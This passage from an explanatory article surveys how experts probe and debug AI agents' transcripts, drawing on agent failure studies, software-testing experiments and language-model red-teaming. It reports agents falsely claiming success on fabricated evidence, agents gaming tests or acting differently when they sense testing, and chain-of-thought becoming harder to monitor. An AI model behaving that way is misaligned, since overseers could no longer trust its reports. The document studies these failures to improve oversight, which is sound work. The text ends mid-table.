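# How human experts find flaws in an AI agent's reasoning

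## What does it mean to probe an AI agent's reasoning?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and reacting to what they return. Probing its reasoning means looking for mistakes it makes along the way, such as misreading a result, assuming something it never checked, or drifting away from what the user asked for. Developers do this before they release an agent. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also do it, as do academic researchers who want to know why agents fail. The work resembles software testing and debugging, and much of what is known about it comes from decades of research in those fields.

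### Agents and transcripts

On its own, a language model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness or scaffold, gives it instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the results to it. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), an AISI paper about software for reading agent runs, reserves "model" for the fixed network weights, "agent" for a model with tools in an environment, and "system" for the agent and the whole set-up around it. People looking for flaws need these distinctions because a run can go wrong at any of these levels.

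Every run leaves a transcript, which many papers call a trajectory or a trace. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes each step of it as containing the agent's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action it takes and the observation the environment returns. The reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers is its chain of thought. Evaluations usually reduce the transcript to a score, which, as Pilditch and colleagues point out, hides abandoned strategies, recoveries and attempts to game the test. Huo and colleagues argue that many failures are visible only in the transcript, which is why so much of the work consists of reading transcripts.

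### An invented example

Suppose a user tells a coding agent that two tests are failing and asks it to fix the cause. At step 1 the agent lists the files. At step 2 it mistypes a file name, gets an error message and tries again. At step 3 it runs the tests and gets a long log. The two failures concern a function that reads dates, but most of the log consists of harmless warnings about a function that prints dates. At step 4 the agent mistakes the warnings for the failures and concludes that the printing function is at fault. It spends steps 5 to 10 rewriting that function and adding new tests for it. At step 11 it runs only the new tests, which pass, and at step 12 it reports that it has fixed the problem, although the two original tests still fail.

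In testing, a failure is observable wrong behaviour, and a fault is the defect that causes it. Here the failure is the false report of success and the unrepaired code, and the fault is the misreading at step 4.

Real runs go wrong in a similar way. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs of command-line coding agents. In one run, the agent tried at step 2 to move into a project's folder. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23. Across all the failed runs, the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16. Misreading output, as in the invented example, accounted for only 4.4% of these errors, while acting on an unverified assumption accounted for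 30.7%. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed results or completion based on fabricated evidence.

### Provoking, recognising and locating

A tester has to do three separate jobs to find the flaw in the example, and may be good at one without being good at the others.

The tester has to provoke the failure. With a short log and no warnings, the agent might well have read the results correctly, and the test would have revealed no flaw. A tester who suspects that agents confuse warnings with failures can build a task with many warnings. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to learn its weaknesses. Testers can work from a script, running cases whose steps and expected results were written beforehand. In exploratory testing, they learn about the system, design tests and run them at the same time, so each result shapes what they try next.

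Reading can be exploratory in the same sense. For *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of agents that choose products online for a user, one researcher first read a subset of transcripts without any scheme and noted where the agent departed from the request. The researcher then applied a codebook to all 200 transcripts, and a second researcher reviewed the annotations. The team tested each suspected weakness separately instead of basing its conclusions on that reading. In one test, it moved a product into a sponsored slot to see whether the agent would stop searching too early.

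The failure is harder to recognise than it looks in the example. A correct run would have produced the same message at step 12, and the passing tests at step 11 seem to support it. The tester needs an oracle, which is whatever a tester uses to decide whether a result is right. Here, the tester could run the full set of tests, or open the log from step 3 if they know what the warnings mean.

Locating means finding the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally for groups of agents that take turns. For a run $\tau$, $Z(\tau)=1$ if the run fails and $Z(\tau)=0$ if it succeeds. The corrected run $\tau^{(i,t)}$ replaces agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ with a correct action, keeps the earlier steps, and adjusts the later ones so that they are correct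 too. The mistake is decisive if $Z(\tau)=1$ and $Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

In the example, either step 4 or step 11 could count as the decisive error. If the agent had run all the tests at step 11, it would have seen the two failures and could still have repaired the right function. The rule picks step 4 because it came first. However, the definition also corrects everything after step $t$, so taken literally, it would make the mistyped file name at step 2 decisive, although that error did no harm. A human annotator still has to judge whether an error mattered.

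Annotators also need a convention for errors that originate outside the agent. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), which deals with agents that search for information, annotators marked the step that called for the problematic evidence if making that call was a mistake. Otherwise, they marked the first step that misread or misused what the call returned. By that convention, step 4 is again the right answer, because running the tests at step 3 was sensible.

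The transcript may not show why the model mistook warnings for failures. Interpretability covers methods for explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings, or from how changes to its inputs affect its outputs.

### Flawed reasoning and bad outcomes

A flaw in reasoning is a step at which the agent treats something as settled that the evidence in front of it does not support. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) compare what the agent treats as settled with the evidence for each requirement of a task. They infer from the agent's next action whether it treats the requirement as met, then look for support in the transcript, separating what the agent wrote from what the environment returned. At step 4 of the example, the agent's own note supports its diagnosis, but the log does not. Vineis and colleagues class a belief supported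 only by the agent's own notes as consistent with the evidence, which suits their purpose of explaining a run to the agent's users. A tester has to be stricter and give the log priority over the notes.

A bad outcome can occur without any such flaw. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, includes a review of saved runs that separates the model's errors from breakdowns of the test itself, such as an unstable machine or a scoring program that does not fit the task. Such breakdowns can be frequent and easy to miss. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned the failed runs that Zhang and colleagues had collected. In 26 of the 58 runs of one hand-built system, a content filter at the model's provider had crashed the run, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, which was scored. The human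 annotators had named a responsible agent in all 25, though agents may well have erred earlier in these runs.

Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of the successful runs in their collection contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. A tester who reads only the failed transcripts misses these errors, and some of them would make the agent fail in a slightly different task.

### Direct and borrowed evidence

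There is less direct evidence than one might expect about how experts find such flaws, and it comes from studies of people who test models or read transcripts. Zhang and colleagues had three experts on AI agents annotate 184 failed runs. Each expert spent between 23 and 31 hours and felt unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. For *AlphaDiana* (2026), three people sorted the same 60 transcript passages into six categories by function, and pairs of them agreed 67.7% of the time on average. Zhao and colleagues had an AI model draft the labels and two people check each one against the full transcript. All three teams mainly wanted reliable labels. They recorded how long people took or how often they agreed, but said little about where their readers looked first or what made them suspicious.

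Some studies of transcripts don't use human readers. Wang and colleagues had the AI model Claude read 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, Claude found evidence, present before the failure, that contradicted the agent's error. It also placed the origin of the problem earlier than the human-labelled decisive step in 37 of the 88 runs where they could compare the two. These findings about agents show what there is for a human reader to find, but they don't measure how well people find it.

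Some of the evidence about the search itself has to come from older fields, where the people studied were not reading an AI agent's transcript. Research on software testing and debugging covers people who look for defects in ordinary programs. In usability evaluation, specialists inspect a product for problems that its users will run into, and studies of this practice provide evidence on how much the specialists differ. Studies of visual search cover people such as baggage screeners and radiologists, who look for rare targets among many harmless images.

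### What limits the transfer

Findings about the person searching for flaws, such as how their attention flags or how a first guess affects the rest of the search, should apply fairly well to testing agents, since the searcher is still a person. It is less safe to apply findings that depend on how programs behave, because agents differ from programs in several ways that matter to a tester.

Given the same input, an ordinary program usually does the same thing, but an agent often does not. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), based on 60,000 transcripts, traced such gaps to the first few percent of the text, where repeated attempts often diverge and then follow different strategies. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026)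 ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on a single machine-learning task. Identical runs of one pairing varied more than the pairings differed from one another, and comparisons based on three runs each put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Debuggers normally start by reproducing the failure, but with an agent this tells them much less. If the tester in the example reruns the task and the agent reads the log correctly, the suspicion may still be right. A single failure also does not show how often the agent makes that mistake.

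Agents also often lack a full specification. For a conventional program, a tester can frequently write down the one correct output. Huo and colleagues note that an agent may have several equally acceptable answers, and that which ones are acceptable can depend on who is asking. In the example, the user's two tests define success, but an agent that writes a research report has no such tests. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows how much a missing specification hurts. They used an AI monitor that read only the opening part of each run. Given just the name of the task, the monitor flagged 18.2% of the cases in which the run was already unrecoverable. Given the task's core requirements as well, it flagged 28.8%. Testers of ordinary software can also measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, but there is no accepted equivalent for an agent's behaviour.

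The record of an agent's run can also be hundreds of pages long. A conventional program often stops with an error message near the place where it broke. Huo and colleagues write that in an agent's run, a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many other decisions have built on it. Finding that wrong decision may be harder than research on people debugging short programs suggests.

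An AI agent may notice signs that it is being tested and change its behavior in response, which an ordinary program does not do. So when a test scenario is obviously artificial, finding no flaws in an agent is weaker evidence than finding none in a program.

An agent's chain of thought may not reflect what drove its action. It is text that the model produced, whereas a debugger shows a programmer the value the program used. This problem is likely to grow. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening. In the example, the tester can rely on the log from step 3 and the edits that began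 at step 5. The agent's explanation at step 4 is a good place to start looking, but the tester still has to check it against the log and the edits.

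## How do expert testers find failures without a script?

Experts who test without a script rely mostly on what they already know about the product and its users. They use this knowledge to decide what to try next and to notice when a result is wrong. The best evidence comes from ordinary software testing, where a researcher sat beside professional testers and filmed them. The evidence on people who test language models comes from interviews and first-hand accounts, mostly about chat models rather than agents.

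### Eight testers on camera

*The Role of the Tester's Knowledge in Exploratory Software Testing* (Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2012) studied eight people in four organisations as they tested software for engineers and energy companies, such as programs for designing buildings in 3D and managing electricity networks. The researchers recorded 12 sessions of one to two and a half hours each. One camera filmed the screen and recorded the conversation, and another filmed the tester. The observer asked the testers to think aloud but prompted them only occasionally, to keep the sessions like normal work. A short interview followed each session.

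Managers had recommended all eight as good testers, but only three had testing or quality assurance as their main job. The others were experts in the product or its field, and some worked in customer service or technical support. On average they had seven years of experience in software engineering and about five in the field the product served.

The testers recognised 88 different failures. For each one, the researchers decided what kind of knowledge had mattered most in recognising it:

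- **System knowledge (41 failures):** how this particular product works, how its features affect one another, and how it has failed before.
- **Domain knowledge (20 failures):** the subject the product deals with, such as structural engineering, and what its users do all day.
- **Generic knowledge (27 failures):** things most software professionals would notice, such as a crash or a table running off the page.

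So testers needed knowledge of the product or its field to find about seven in ten failures. The categories overlap, since a failure in the domain group often took some system knowledge too. One researcher did the main coding alone, and the eight testers were hand-picked. Itkonen and colleagues warn against drawing statistical conclusions from the percentages.

### Knowing that a result is wrong

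The testers had no detailed descriptions of what each test should produce, so they most often used their own knowledge to judge whether the results were correct. One tester saw the date 1.1.1970 in a report where a date field had been empty. She recognized the problem at once because she had seen it in other parts of the system. Another was testing a program that produces control files for machines that make steel parts, and noticed that it was producing the files for concrete parts as well. The program had not crashed or shown an error, and a tester who knew nothing about construction could easily have missed the problem.

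The testers could often tell that something was wrong without knowing exactly what the right result would be. They compared a feature with its earlier behaviour, or with similar features elsewhere in the product. One noticed that a new feature lacked the cross-reference links that similar features always had. Others refreshed a view that was marked as up to date and saw its contents change. Some repeated a calculation in another tool. When they were unsure what the software was supposed to do, they preferred to ask a developer rather than search the documentation.

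Comparisons like these should also help in testing AI agents. A tester may not know what the ideal research report looks like, but can still see that the agent's summary contradicts the page the agent just read. This is an inference from ordinary software testing, since nobody in the field study was testing an agent.

Testers who use their personal knowledge as the oracle can miss visible failures. Itkonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Basili and Selby, published in 1987, in which participants recognised only 70% of the observable failures. If a set of tests provokes half of a program's failures and the tester recognises 70% of those, the tester finds 35% of the total. We can't tell from the field study how often its eight testers missed visible failures, because it counted only the failures they recognised.

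### Knowing what to try

Knowledge also helped the testers decide what to test. One knew that customers sometimes upgrade the software in the middle of a project, although the company advises against this. He therefore saved a complicated model in the old version and opened it in the new one. Anybody could have recognised the resulting failure, but thinking of the test took experience of how customers really work.

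Another tester had seen the system mishandle very long text, so he filled input fields to their maximum length. He soon found the end of his text in a field of a different window. He knew from past failures both what to test and what symptom to look for.

Testers who work without a script still use recognizable methods. Itkonen (2011), in *Empirical studies on exploratory software testing*, also describes an earlier study in which he observed 11 practitioners and identified 22 testing practices. Nine were ways of approaching a whole session, and 13 were techniques for carrying out individual tests. Several closely resembled textbook methods for writing test cases, such as trying values at the edge of the permitted range. The testers used these methods when they suited the situation, rather than working through them systematically.

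People who test agents can build similar knowledge. Someone who has read many transcripts of one agent may remember that it tends to accept empty results as correct, and can design a task in which an empty result signals a problem. Some of this knowledge will probably go out of date when the developer replaces the underlying model, but knowledge of the users' work should last longer.

### Failures nobody was looking for

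Of the 88 failures, 18 (20%) were outside the feature the tester had set out to test. Itkonen and colleagues call these windfall failures. Testers came across them while preparing data, following a hunch, or using one part of the program to investigate a problem in another. The main factor in recognising them was generic knowledge in 61% of cases and system knowledge in the rest, but never domain knowledge.

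The researchers suggest that windfall failures are a major reason why exploratory testing is efficient. They could not test this because their study had no comparison group working from scripts. A tester following a script can also notice an unrelated error message, but may have fewer reasons to explore other parts of the program.

The researchers also counted how many inputs or conditions had to come together to produce each failure. In one case, a list with several levels collapsed whenever the user changed the sorting order. This took two conditions, since the tester had to open the levels and then change the order. Most failures were at least as simple:

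| Conditions needed | Share of the 88 failures |
|---|---|
| None (visible without doing anything) | 8% |
| One | 45% |
| Two | 26% |
| Three | 7% |
| Unclear | 14% |

Failures that testers recognised through domain knowledge were especially easy to provoke. Testers needed at most one condition to provoke 80% of them, compared with 46% of the failures recognised through system knowledge. Itkonen and colleagues conclude that people who know the field but have little training in testing can find many failures, as long as they know what a wrong result looks like.

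This conclusion is uncertain because nobody knew how many failures the products contained. Failures with complicated triggers may have been rare, or the testers may have missed most of them. The researchers wonder whether the many easy problems kept the testers from finding harder ones. They also didn't know which reported problems the companies later judged worth fixing. Many testers said they seemed to find more problems than usual while someone was watching.

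Because an agent's runs vary, a tester who has found the right combination of conditions may still see no failure the first time.

### Does a script help?

Three experiments have compared exploratory testing with scripted testing. All of them used jEdit, a text editor for programmers. It already had some defects, and the researchers planted more.

In the first experiment, published in 2007, 79 students each tested one set of features with test cases they had written in advance and another set without any. Each session lasted 90 minutes. Itkonen reports that the students found an average of 7.04 defects without test cases and 6.37 with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.088). Writing the test cases took them another seven hours on average. They also filed about twice as many false reports when they used test cases. A false report described a defect that did not exist, repeated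 an earlier report or made no sense to the researchers.

Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, repeated the experiment with 51 students, without the time limit and with fewer features to test. This time the students found slightly more defects with test cases, but again the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.093). Scripted testing took an average of 19.5 hours, including 14.1 to design the test cases, while exploratory testing took 4.6 hours. Scripted testing again produced more false reports.

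Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014) found a much larger difference in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*. They divided 46 students and 24 practitioners into an exploratory group and a scripted group. The exploratory group found an average of 8.34 defects per person, and the scripted group found 1.83.

| | First experiment | Replication | Afzal and colleagues |
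|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 79 students | 51 students | 46 students, 24 practitioners |
| Hours per person, exploratory | 1.5 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Hours per person, scripted (with test design) | 8.5 | 19.5 | 1.5 |
| Defects per person, exploratory | 7.04 | 5.47 | 8.34 |
| Defects per person, scripted | 6.37 | 6.06 | 1.83 |
| False reports per person, exploratory | 1.03 | 1.84 | 0.77 |
| False reports per person, scripted | 2.08 | 2.90 | 1.26 |

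The results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments allotted time differently. Afzal and colleagues gave both groups 90 minutes for everything, so the scripted group had to write its test cases in that time and had less left to run them. In the earlier experiments, the students had written theirs beforehand. Together, the results suggest that test cases add little to the number of defects a person finds, and that writing them takes time the person could have spent testing. A team that already has good test cases has already spent that time, and the experiments give it no reason to throw them away.

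The evidence on false reports is less consistent. Both student experiments found significantly more false reports with scripted testing. Afzal and colleagues counted 44 with scripts and 27 without, but the difference was not significant. Their breakdown by students and practitioners adds up to 44 for each approach, so this result deserves little weight. Afzal and colleagues suggest that people working through test cases concentrate on one test at a time and overlook how the whole system behaves, but they didn't test that explanation.

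Afzal and colleagues also compared how difficult the defects were. Of the defects the exploratory group found, 35% needed a combination of two or more inputs, compared with 21% for the scripted group. Practitioners did somewhat better than students with either approach, but the difference was not significant. Afzal and colleagues point out that practitioners and students knew equally well what a text editor should do. This fits the field study, in which knowledge of the product and its domain mattered more than elaborate test design.

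In the replication, the time students spent on exploratory testing had almost no correlation with the number of defects they found (0.03), compared with a correlation of 0.45 for running scripted tests. The students reported their own hours and decided when to stop, so these figures don't show whether giving exploratory testers more time would help them find more defects.

Scripts have other uses, such as letting a team repeat a test exactly. In Itkonen's interviews at three companies, people who liked exploratory testing still complained that it was hard to know what they had covered and that the results depended heavily on who did the testing.

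### A practitioner's objections

Michael Bolton, a consultant, argues in DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency* that the first experiment is too weak to support exploratory testing, even though he teaches it. Of the 79 students, 63 had no testing experience. Bolton compares them to novice jugglers, who would probably drop as many balls as knives.

Bolton's most serious complaint is that the original paper described the two approaches as about equally efficient and mentioned the seven hours of preparation only near the end. With preparation included, the scripted approach took more than five times as long for the same result. Bolton also saw no sign that the students had been trained in exploratory testing. He objected that they had no second round in which to use what they had learned, and that the study counted defects without examining how the testers thought.

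Itkonen and Mäntylä have since answered some of these points. They write that the students had been taught about exploratory testing before the first experiment, and that those in the replication had a 90-minute lecture and private study on it. This may not be enough to make anyone good at it, and they accept that student results apply only to novice testers in industry. They also reanalysed the first experiment with preparation time included and found that the exploratory approach had revealed 1.64 more defects per hour, which supports Bolton on this point.

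Afzal and colleagues partly answered the objection about novices by including practitioners, and the filmed sessions provide the missing account of how testers think. Bolton's point about repeated rounds is still largely unanswered, because Afzal and colleagues also gave each person only one session.

All three experiments are also limited because Itkonen was an author of each and each used the same text editor, a small, familiar program with a user guide that describes what it should do. Writing scripts probably takes time away from testing an AI agent too, but how large the advantage of exploring would be is unknown.

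### How people red-team language models

Red-teamers of language models started with much less information than the engineers' testers had. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of them for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT had made such models easy for anyone to use. The researchers approached the most active people in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The group included research scientists, software engineers, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. After the first interview, the researchers asked people to share their screens and demonstrate their methods, because concrete examples made the conversations more productive.

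There was no agreed name for the work. Six people called it prompt engineering and four called it red teaming, and the interviews produced at least 18 less common terms, including "alchemy". Inie and colleagues identify five features of it:

- People look for the limits of the model.
- They do not intend to cause harm.
- They work by hand, without automated attacks.
- They build on one another's discoveries.
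- They have what the researchers call an alchemist mindset, which means that they mix things together and see what happens, often without a theory of why it works.

One participant compared the work to hacking at something with a machete.

The interviews suggest that red-teamers learned about a model largely by using it. Playing games with it, looking for recipes and learning the vocabulary of an unfamiliar subject all taught them something about how it behaved. The testers in the field study had learned their products in a similar way, through years of use and customer support, but the red-teamers publicly shared much more of what they learned. One participant had published a well-known collection of examples and stressed that other people had come up with most of them.

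They also needed an oracle, a way to tell whether a behavior counts as a failure. One participant defined red teaming as getting the model to do something that its creators did not want. By that definition, the tester has to know or guess what the creators wanted. Anyone who can read a chat model's answer can usually judge it, but an agent is harder to judge because the tester may have to assess a whole transcript.

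The study describes how people worked but does not measure how well their approaches worked. Inie and colleagues do not count how many participants took each approach, because they wanted to map the range of what people do. Their sample leans towards people who publish their results. It is also mostly male, partly because only four of the 12 non-male practitioners they approached agreed to take part. The interviews are almost four years old, from a time when few people were testing agents.

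Later advice from professionals puts more weight on preparation. The first of eight lessons in Bullwinkel's *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2024) is to understand what the system can do and where people will use it. This is close to what the field study calls system and domain knowledge. Another lesson is that automation can help cover more of the risks, but human work remains crucial.

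### From a single failure to a flaw

Getting a language model to misbehave once may prove very little, because developers already know that this will sometimes happen. The organisers of a red-teaming contest at the DEF CON hacking convention in August 2024 therefore asked for more than a single instance. The contestants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with its model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design.

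Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's CSET, won the prize for the best single submission and wrote an account of how he did it. He began in the usual way, by getting the model to give one answer it should have refused. This earned him a small bounty once he added some statistics. The next day the organisers introduced a harder level, which required hundreds of samples and a statistically significant result. Shea-Blymyer didn't understand what they wanted, so he asked an organiser and read the articles they recommended. He then realised he should be attacking the claims in the model card.

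One such claim was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single bad answer is compatible with that claim. Suppose that a tester asks $n$ such questions and the model really does refuse 95% of them, independently each time. The probability of getting $k$ or more bad answers is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, 0.05^{i}\, 0.95^{\,n-i}.$$

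If the card's claim is true, a test of 20 questions would still produce two or more bad answers 26% of the time, while a test of 100 questions would produce ten or more only about 3% of the time. The observed failure rate is 10% in both cases, but only the larger sample gives a good reason to doubt the card. The questions also have to vary, because asking the same one a hundred times mainly shows how the model responds to that question.

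Shea-Blymyer instead looked for a use that the model card did not cover and in which mistakes could hurt people. He settled on legal advice because he remembered a lawyer who had got into trouble by using ChatGPT for legal research. At first he tried to get the model to agree with common misconceptions about the law. It often did, but he had to read every answer closely to be sure. He then asked it to summarise laws he had made up. Any summary had to be false, so he could judge an answer almost at a glance.

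He had designed the test with a built-in oracle, a way to tell whether an answer is right. This helps anyone who needs hundreds of samples, especially with agents, where each sample is a whole transcript. But a test chosen because it is easy to judge may not resemble what users ask for. A real lawyer is more likely to ask about a law that exists, and errors in those answers are harder to spot.

His first report contained eight prompts. The judges replied that it was promising but that he needed 20, so he wrote 12 more. As a result, the model card gained a warning that the model might give professional advice by accident and was no substitute for a qualified professional. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* calls the contest's emphasis on process and rigour a step in the right direction.

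Shea-Blymyer attributes his success to understanding what counted as a flaw, knowing in general what language models get wrong, and having a sense of which mistakes would do harm. This is one winner's explanation, and other contestants may have worked the same way and won nothing. He also thought his own knowledge would not be enough for a proper evaluation. To test whether a model can give legal advice, he writes, a developer would need a panel of lawyers to help design the tests and judge the answers.

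## How do experts trace a failure back to the step that caused it?

Experts usually start from the symptom, form a rough idea of its cause and look for evidence for or against it. Most of what we know about this comes from watching people debug ordinary programs. The few studies of people debugging agents are small and mainly evaluate new tools. They do show that finding a suspicious step in a transcript is not enough to prove it caused the failure. To confirm that, someone has to change the step and run the agent again, usually more than once.

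### Debugging as a search

A failed run has many possible causes, and every check takes time, so it pays to choose the check that would rule out the most. Suppose that a tester gives a yes-or-no check a probability $q$ of coming out "yes". The information the tester can expect from it, in bits, is

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

A yes-or-no check gives the most information, one bit on average, when both answers are equally likely ($q = 1/2$), and none when the tester already knows the answer. If all 64 steps of a run are equally suspect, and the tester can tell at any point whether the run is still on course, the tester can find the first wrong step in six checks by checking the middle of the run and then, each time, the middle of the half that remains.

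This arithmetic explains why some checks are worth more than others, though nobody does it while debugging. In the invented example from the first section, the agent reports success although two tests still fail. The tester might suspect that the agent misread the log, or that it picked the right function and repaired it badly. The tester can tell which by looking at the agent's first edit. If the edit changes the printing function, the mistake came earlier. If it changes the function that reads dates, the tester should look at the repair. Rereading the final report wouldn't help, because it would look the same in both cases.

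Repeatedly halving a run to find the faulty step is less reliable with agents than with programs. Agents often recover from errors, so when an expert finds a mistake in the middle of a run, the decisive step may still come later. Checking whether a run is still on course at step 32 may also require reading most of the first 31 steps.

### Working backward and reading forward

LaToza's software engineering lecture slides (2019) describe the two main directions of search. A programmer working backward finds the statement that produced the wrong output and follows its dependencies back to the faulty line. A programmer working forward starts from the event that triggered the wrong behaviour and follows the program until it reaches an incorrect state.

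Working backward takes less effort when the symptom is specific and there are few possible causes to check at each step back. In Zhao and colleagues' example of the misplaced website, a reader who starts from the error message at step 23 can ask where the files are and which command was supposed to set the folder, and may reach the mistake at step 2 after checking only a few steps. Someone reading from the beginning would reach step 2 almost at once, but would have little reason to stop there because the command printed nothing.

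Reading forward takes less work when the run is short or the symptom is vague. If a research agent's report is merely thin, the expert has no wrong sentence to trace back to a cause. Omissions are also hard to trace backward, because a check that the agent never made leaves nothing in the transcript to follow. An expert who knows the task and reads forward can notice when the agent moves on without checking.

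Good tools can make working backward much easier. Ko and Myers built the Whyline, a debugger for Java programs that lets developers select a question about the program's output and helps them trace that output to its causes. In an experiment with two real bug reports, developers using it succeeded about three times as often as those using a conventional debugger, which pauses the program at points they choose. The Whyline can trace causes because a program's dependencies are exact. A transcript has no such links, so the reader has to infer which earlier text influenced a step. Any of the text the model received before that step may have done so, and the model usually receives much of what came before.

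### What programmers do when someone is watching

The direction of search may matter less than how firmly the searcher holds to a first idea. For *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, Vessey (1985) recorded 16 professional programmers at a government computer centre in Brisbane thinking aloud as they debugged a program that printed a sales report. Vessey had removed one line that reset a marker, so the program kept reprinting numbers that should have appeared once. Each programmer received the code, some input data, and both the correct and the incorrect output.

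The programmers whom Vessey classed as experts took an average of 15 minutes 40 seconds, and the novices took 28 minutes 3 seconds. The experts' first guesses were no better than the novices'. Only one of the 16 programmers named the right cause as a hypothesis, and the others found it while working out how the program behaved. The experts differed from the novices in being less committed to their guesses. Four programmers, all novices, were so sure of an early idea that they failed to understand the program or to check their own repair. The five who proposed a wrong repair were also all novices.

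Success did not depend on whether people started with the output or the code, or on whether they read the code in the order it was listed or the order it would run. The experts kept several possibilities open and built a picture of how the whole program worked. One novice who had no such picture found the error after 13 and a half minutes, then needed another 25 to convince himself he was right.

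The gap in speed is less impressive than it looks, because Vessey used the same recordings to decide who was an expert, based on how often the programmers jumped to another part of the material, switched activity or went back to re-examine the problem. People who jump around a lot will probably take longer anyway. When she grouped the programmers by their managers' ratings instead, the two groups averaged 20 minutes 24 seconds and 23 minutes 19 seconds. The fastest programmer had two weeks' professional experience.

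In four experiments, students who knew the programming language LISP reasonably well could usually fix a bug once they had found it, but had trouble finding the faulty line. Their search strategy affected which lines they looked at, but had little effect on whether they recognised a faulty line when they reached it. They also used different strategies for their own programs than for other people's. Someone reading an agent's transcript is always in a position like that of the students debugging other people's programs.

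Professionals debug their own code less systematically than the textbook account of forming and testing hypotheses suggests. In *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, Li and Coblenz (2026) watched seven developers at work and analysed recordings of five others who stream their programming online. The 12 spent about 11 hours on 17 debugging tasks. The developers reproduced the problem, built a mental model of the relevant code, which was most of the work, then wrote a fix and checked it.

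The developers mixed forward and backward tracing, often using one inside the other. They learned only as much as they needed to fix the bug, which Li and Coblenz call knowledge avoidance. Many of their explanations were too vague to test, and the developers refined them as they learned more. Li and Coblenz suggest this is why developers say in interviews that they form and test hypotheses, while observers see a messier process. The developers also consulted colleagues and studied the code's history more than earlier research had reported. The sample is small and excludes emergencies because the researchers had to schedule sessions in advance.

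Information foraging theory compares this kind of search to an animal looking for food. The searcher follows cues to where the cause seems likely to be, and leaves when a place stops yielding useful information. One developer in the study stepped into a function, said it was the one they needed, and skimmed the names of the functions and variables in it. The developer then admitted to not knowing what was going on and asked an AI tool for an explanation.

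A transcript also has cues, such as error messages, repeated commands and sudden changes of plan, but these can mislead. In the invented example, the harmless typing mistake at step 2 produced an error message while the misreading at step 4 produced none, so a reader who looks only for error messages will spend time on the wrong step.

### A protocol for tracing agents backward

*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets out backward tracing as a written procedure for labelling failed runs of coding agents. The annotator starts from the failing test's output, finds the preceding step that produced the error, and asks which earlier decision led to that step. The annotator repeats the question until the earlier steps contain no error or the cause is unrelated to the agent's earlier decisions. The chain ends at the earliest decision that set off the failure, which corresponds to the decisive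 step.

The researchers did all the annotation themselves. Each annotator had the task description, a reference solution and access to the agent's environment. One person read all the transcripts for a given task, which came from up to 15 combinations of model and agent framework. After seeing several agents attempt the same repair, a reader knows what a sound attempt looks like and where agents tend to go wrong.

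Some cases needed extra rules. When an installation failed because of a network problem, annotators blamed the agent only if it could have avoided that path, and they inspected the environment to check. When they could not decide whether a step was wrong, such as when a patch was partly correct, they marked the step as incorrect and noted their doubt.

For a random 15% of the transcripts, a second person repeated the work independently. They agreed on the decisive step with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

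$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A value of 0.73 means that the annotators' agreement was 73% of the way from chance to perfect. This is good for such a difficult judgement, though other teams of annotators have agreed much less. It shows that people can apply the procedure consistently, but two readers can still agree on the wrong step because the same mistaken explanation seems plausible to both. The annotators assigned the labels by reading and did not rerun the agent with the suspected step changed.

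The labels may also help experts decide where to look first. Problems with the environment or missing software mostly occurred early in the runs. Edits in the wrong place, wrong hypotheses and misread test results mostly came later, when the agent was changing code or checking it. In failed runs, the agents gathered useful information almost as often as in successful ones, but they made fewer correct changes with it. So it may be worth looking closely at the point where an agent stops exploring and starts to act.

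### Does a better display help?

In *AgentStepper*, Hutter and Pradel (2026) tested whether people find faults more easily with a debugger built for coding agents. The debugger shows a run as two parallel conversations, one between the agent program and the model and the other between the program and its tools. It also summarises each event in a sentence and displays every change to the code.

Twelve people took part, half of them computer science students and half PhD candidates. Six used AgentStepper, and six read the raw logs in an ordinary code editor. In one task, they answered 14 questions about a run in which an agent got stuck repeating the same edit. In two others, they had 12 minutes each to find a bug that had made an agent fail.

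| | AgentStepper | Raw logs |
|---|---|---|
| Median score on questions about the run | 67% | 64% |
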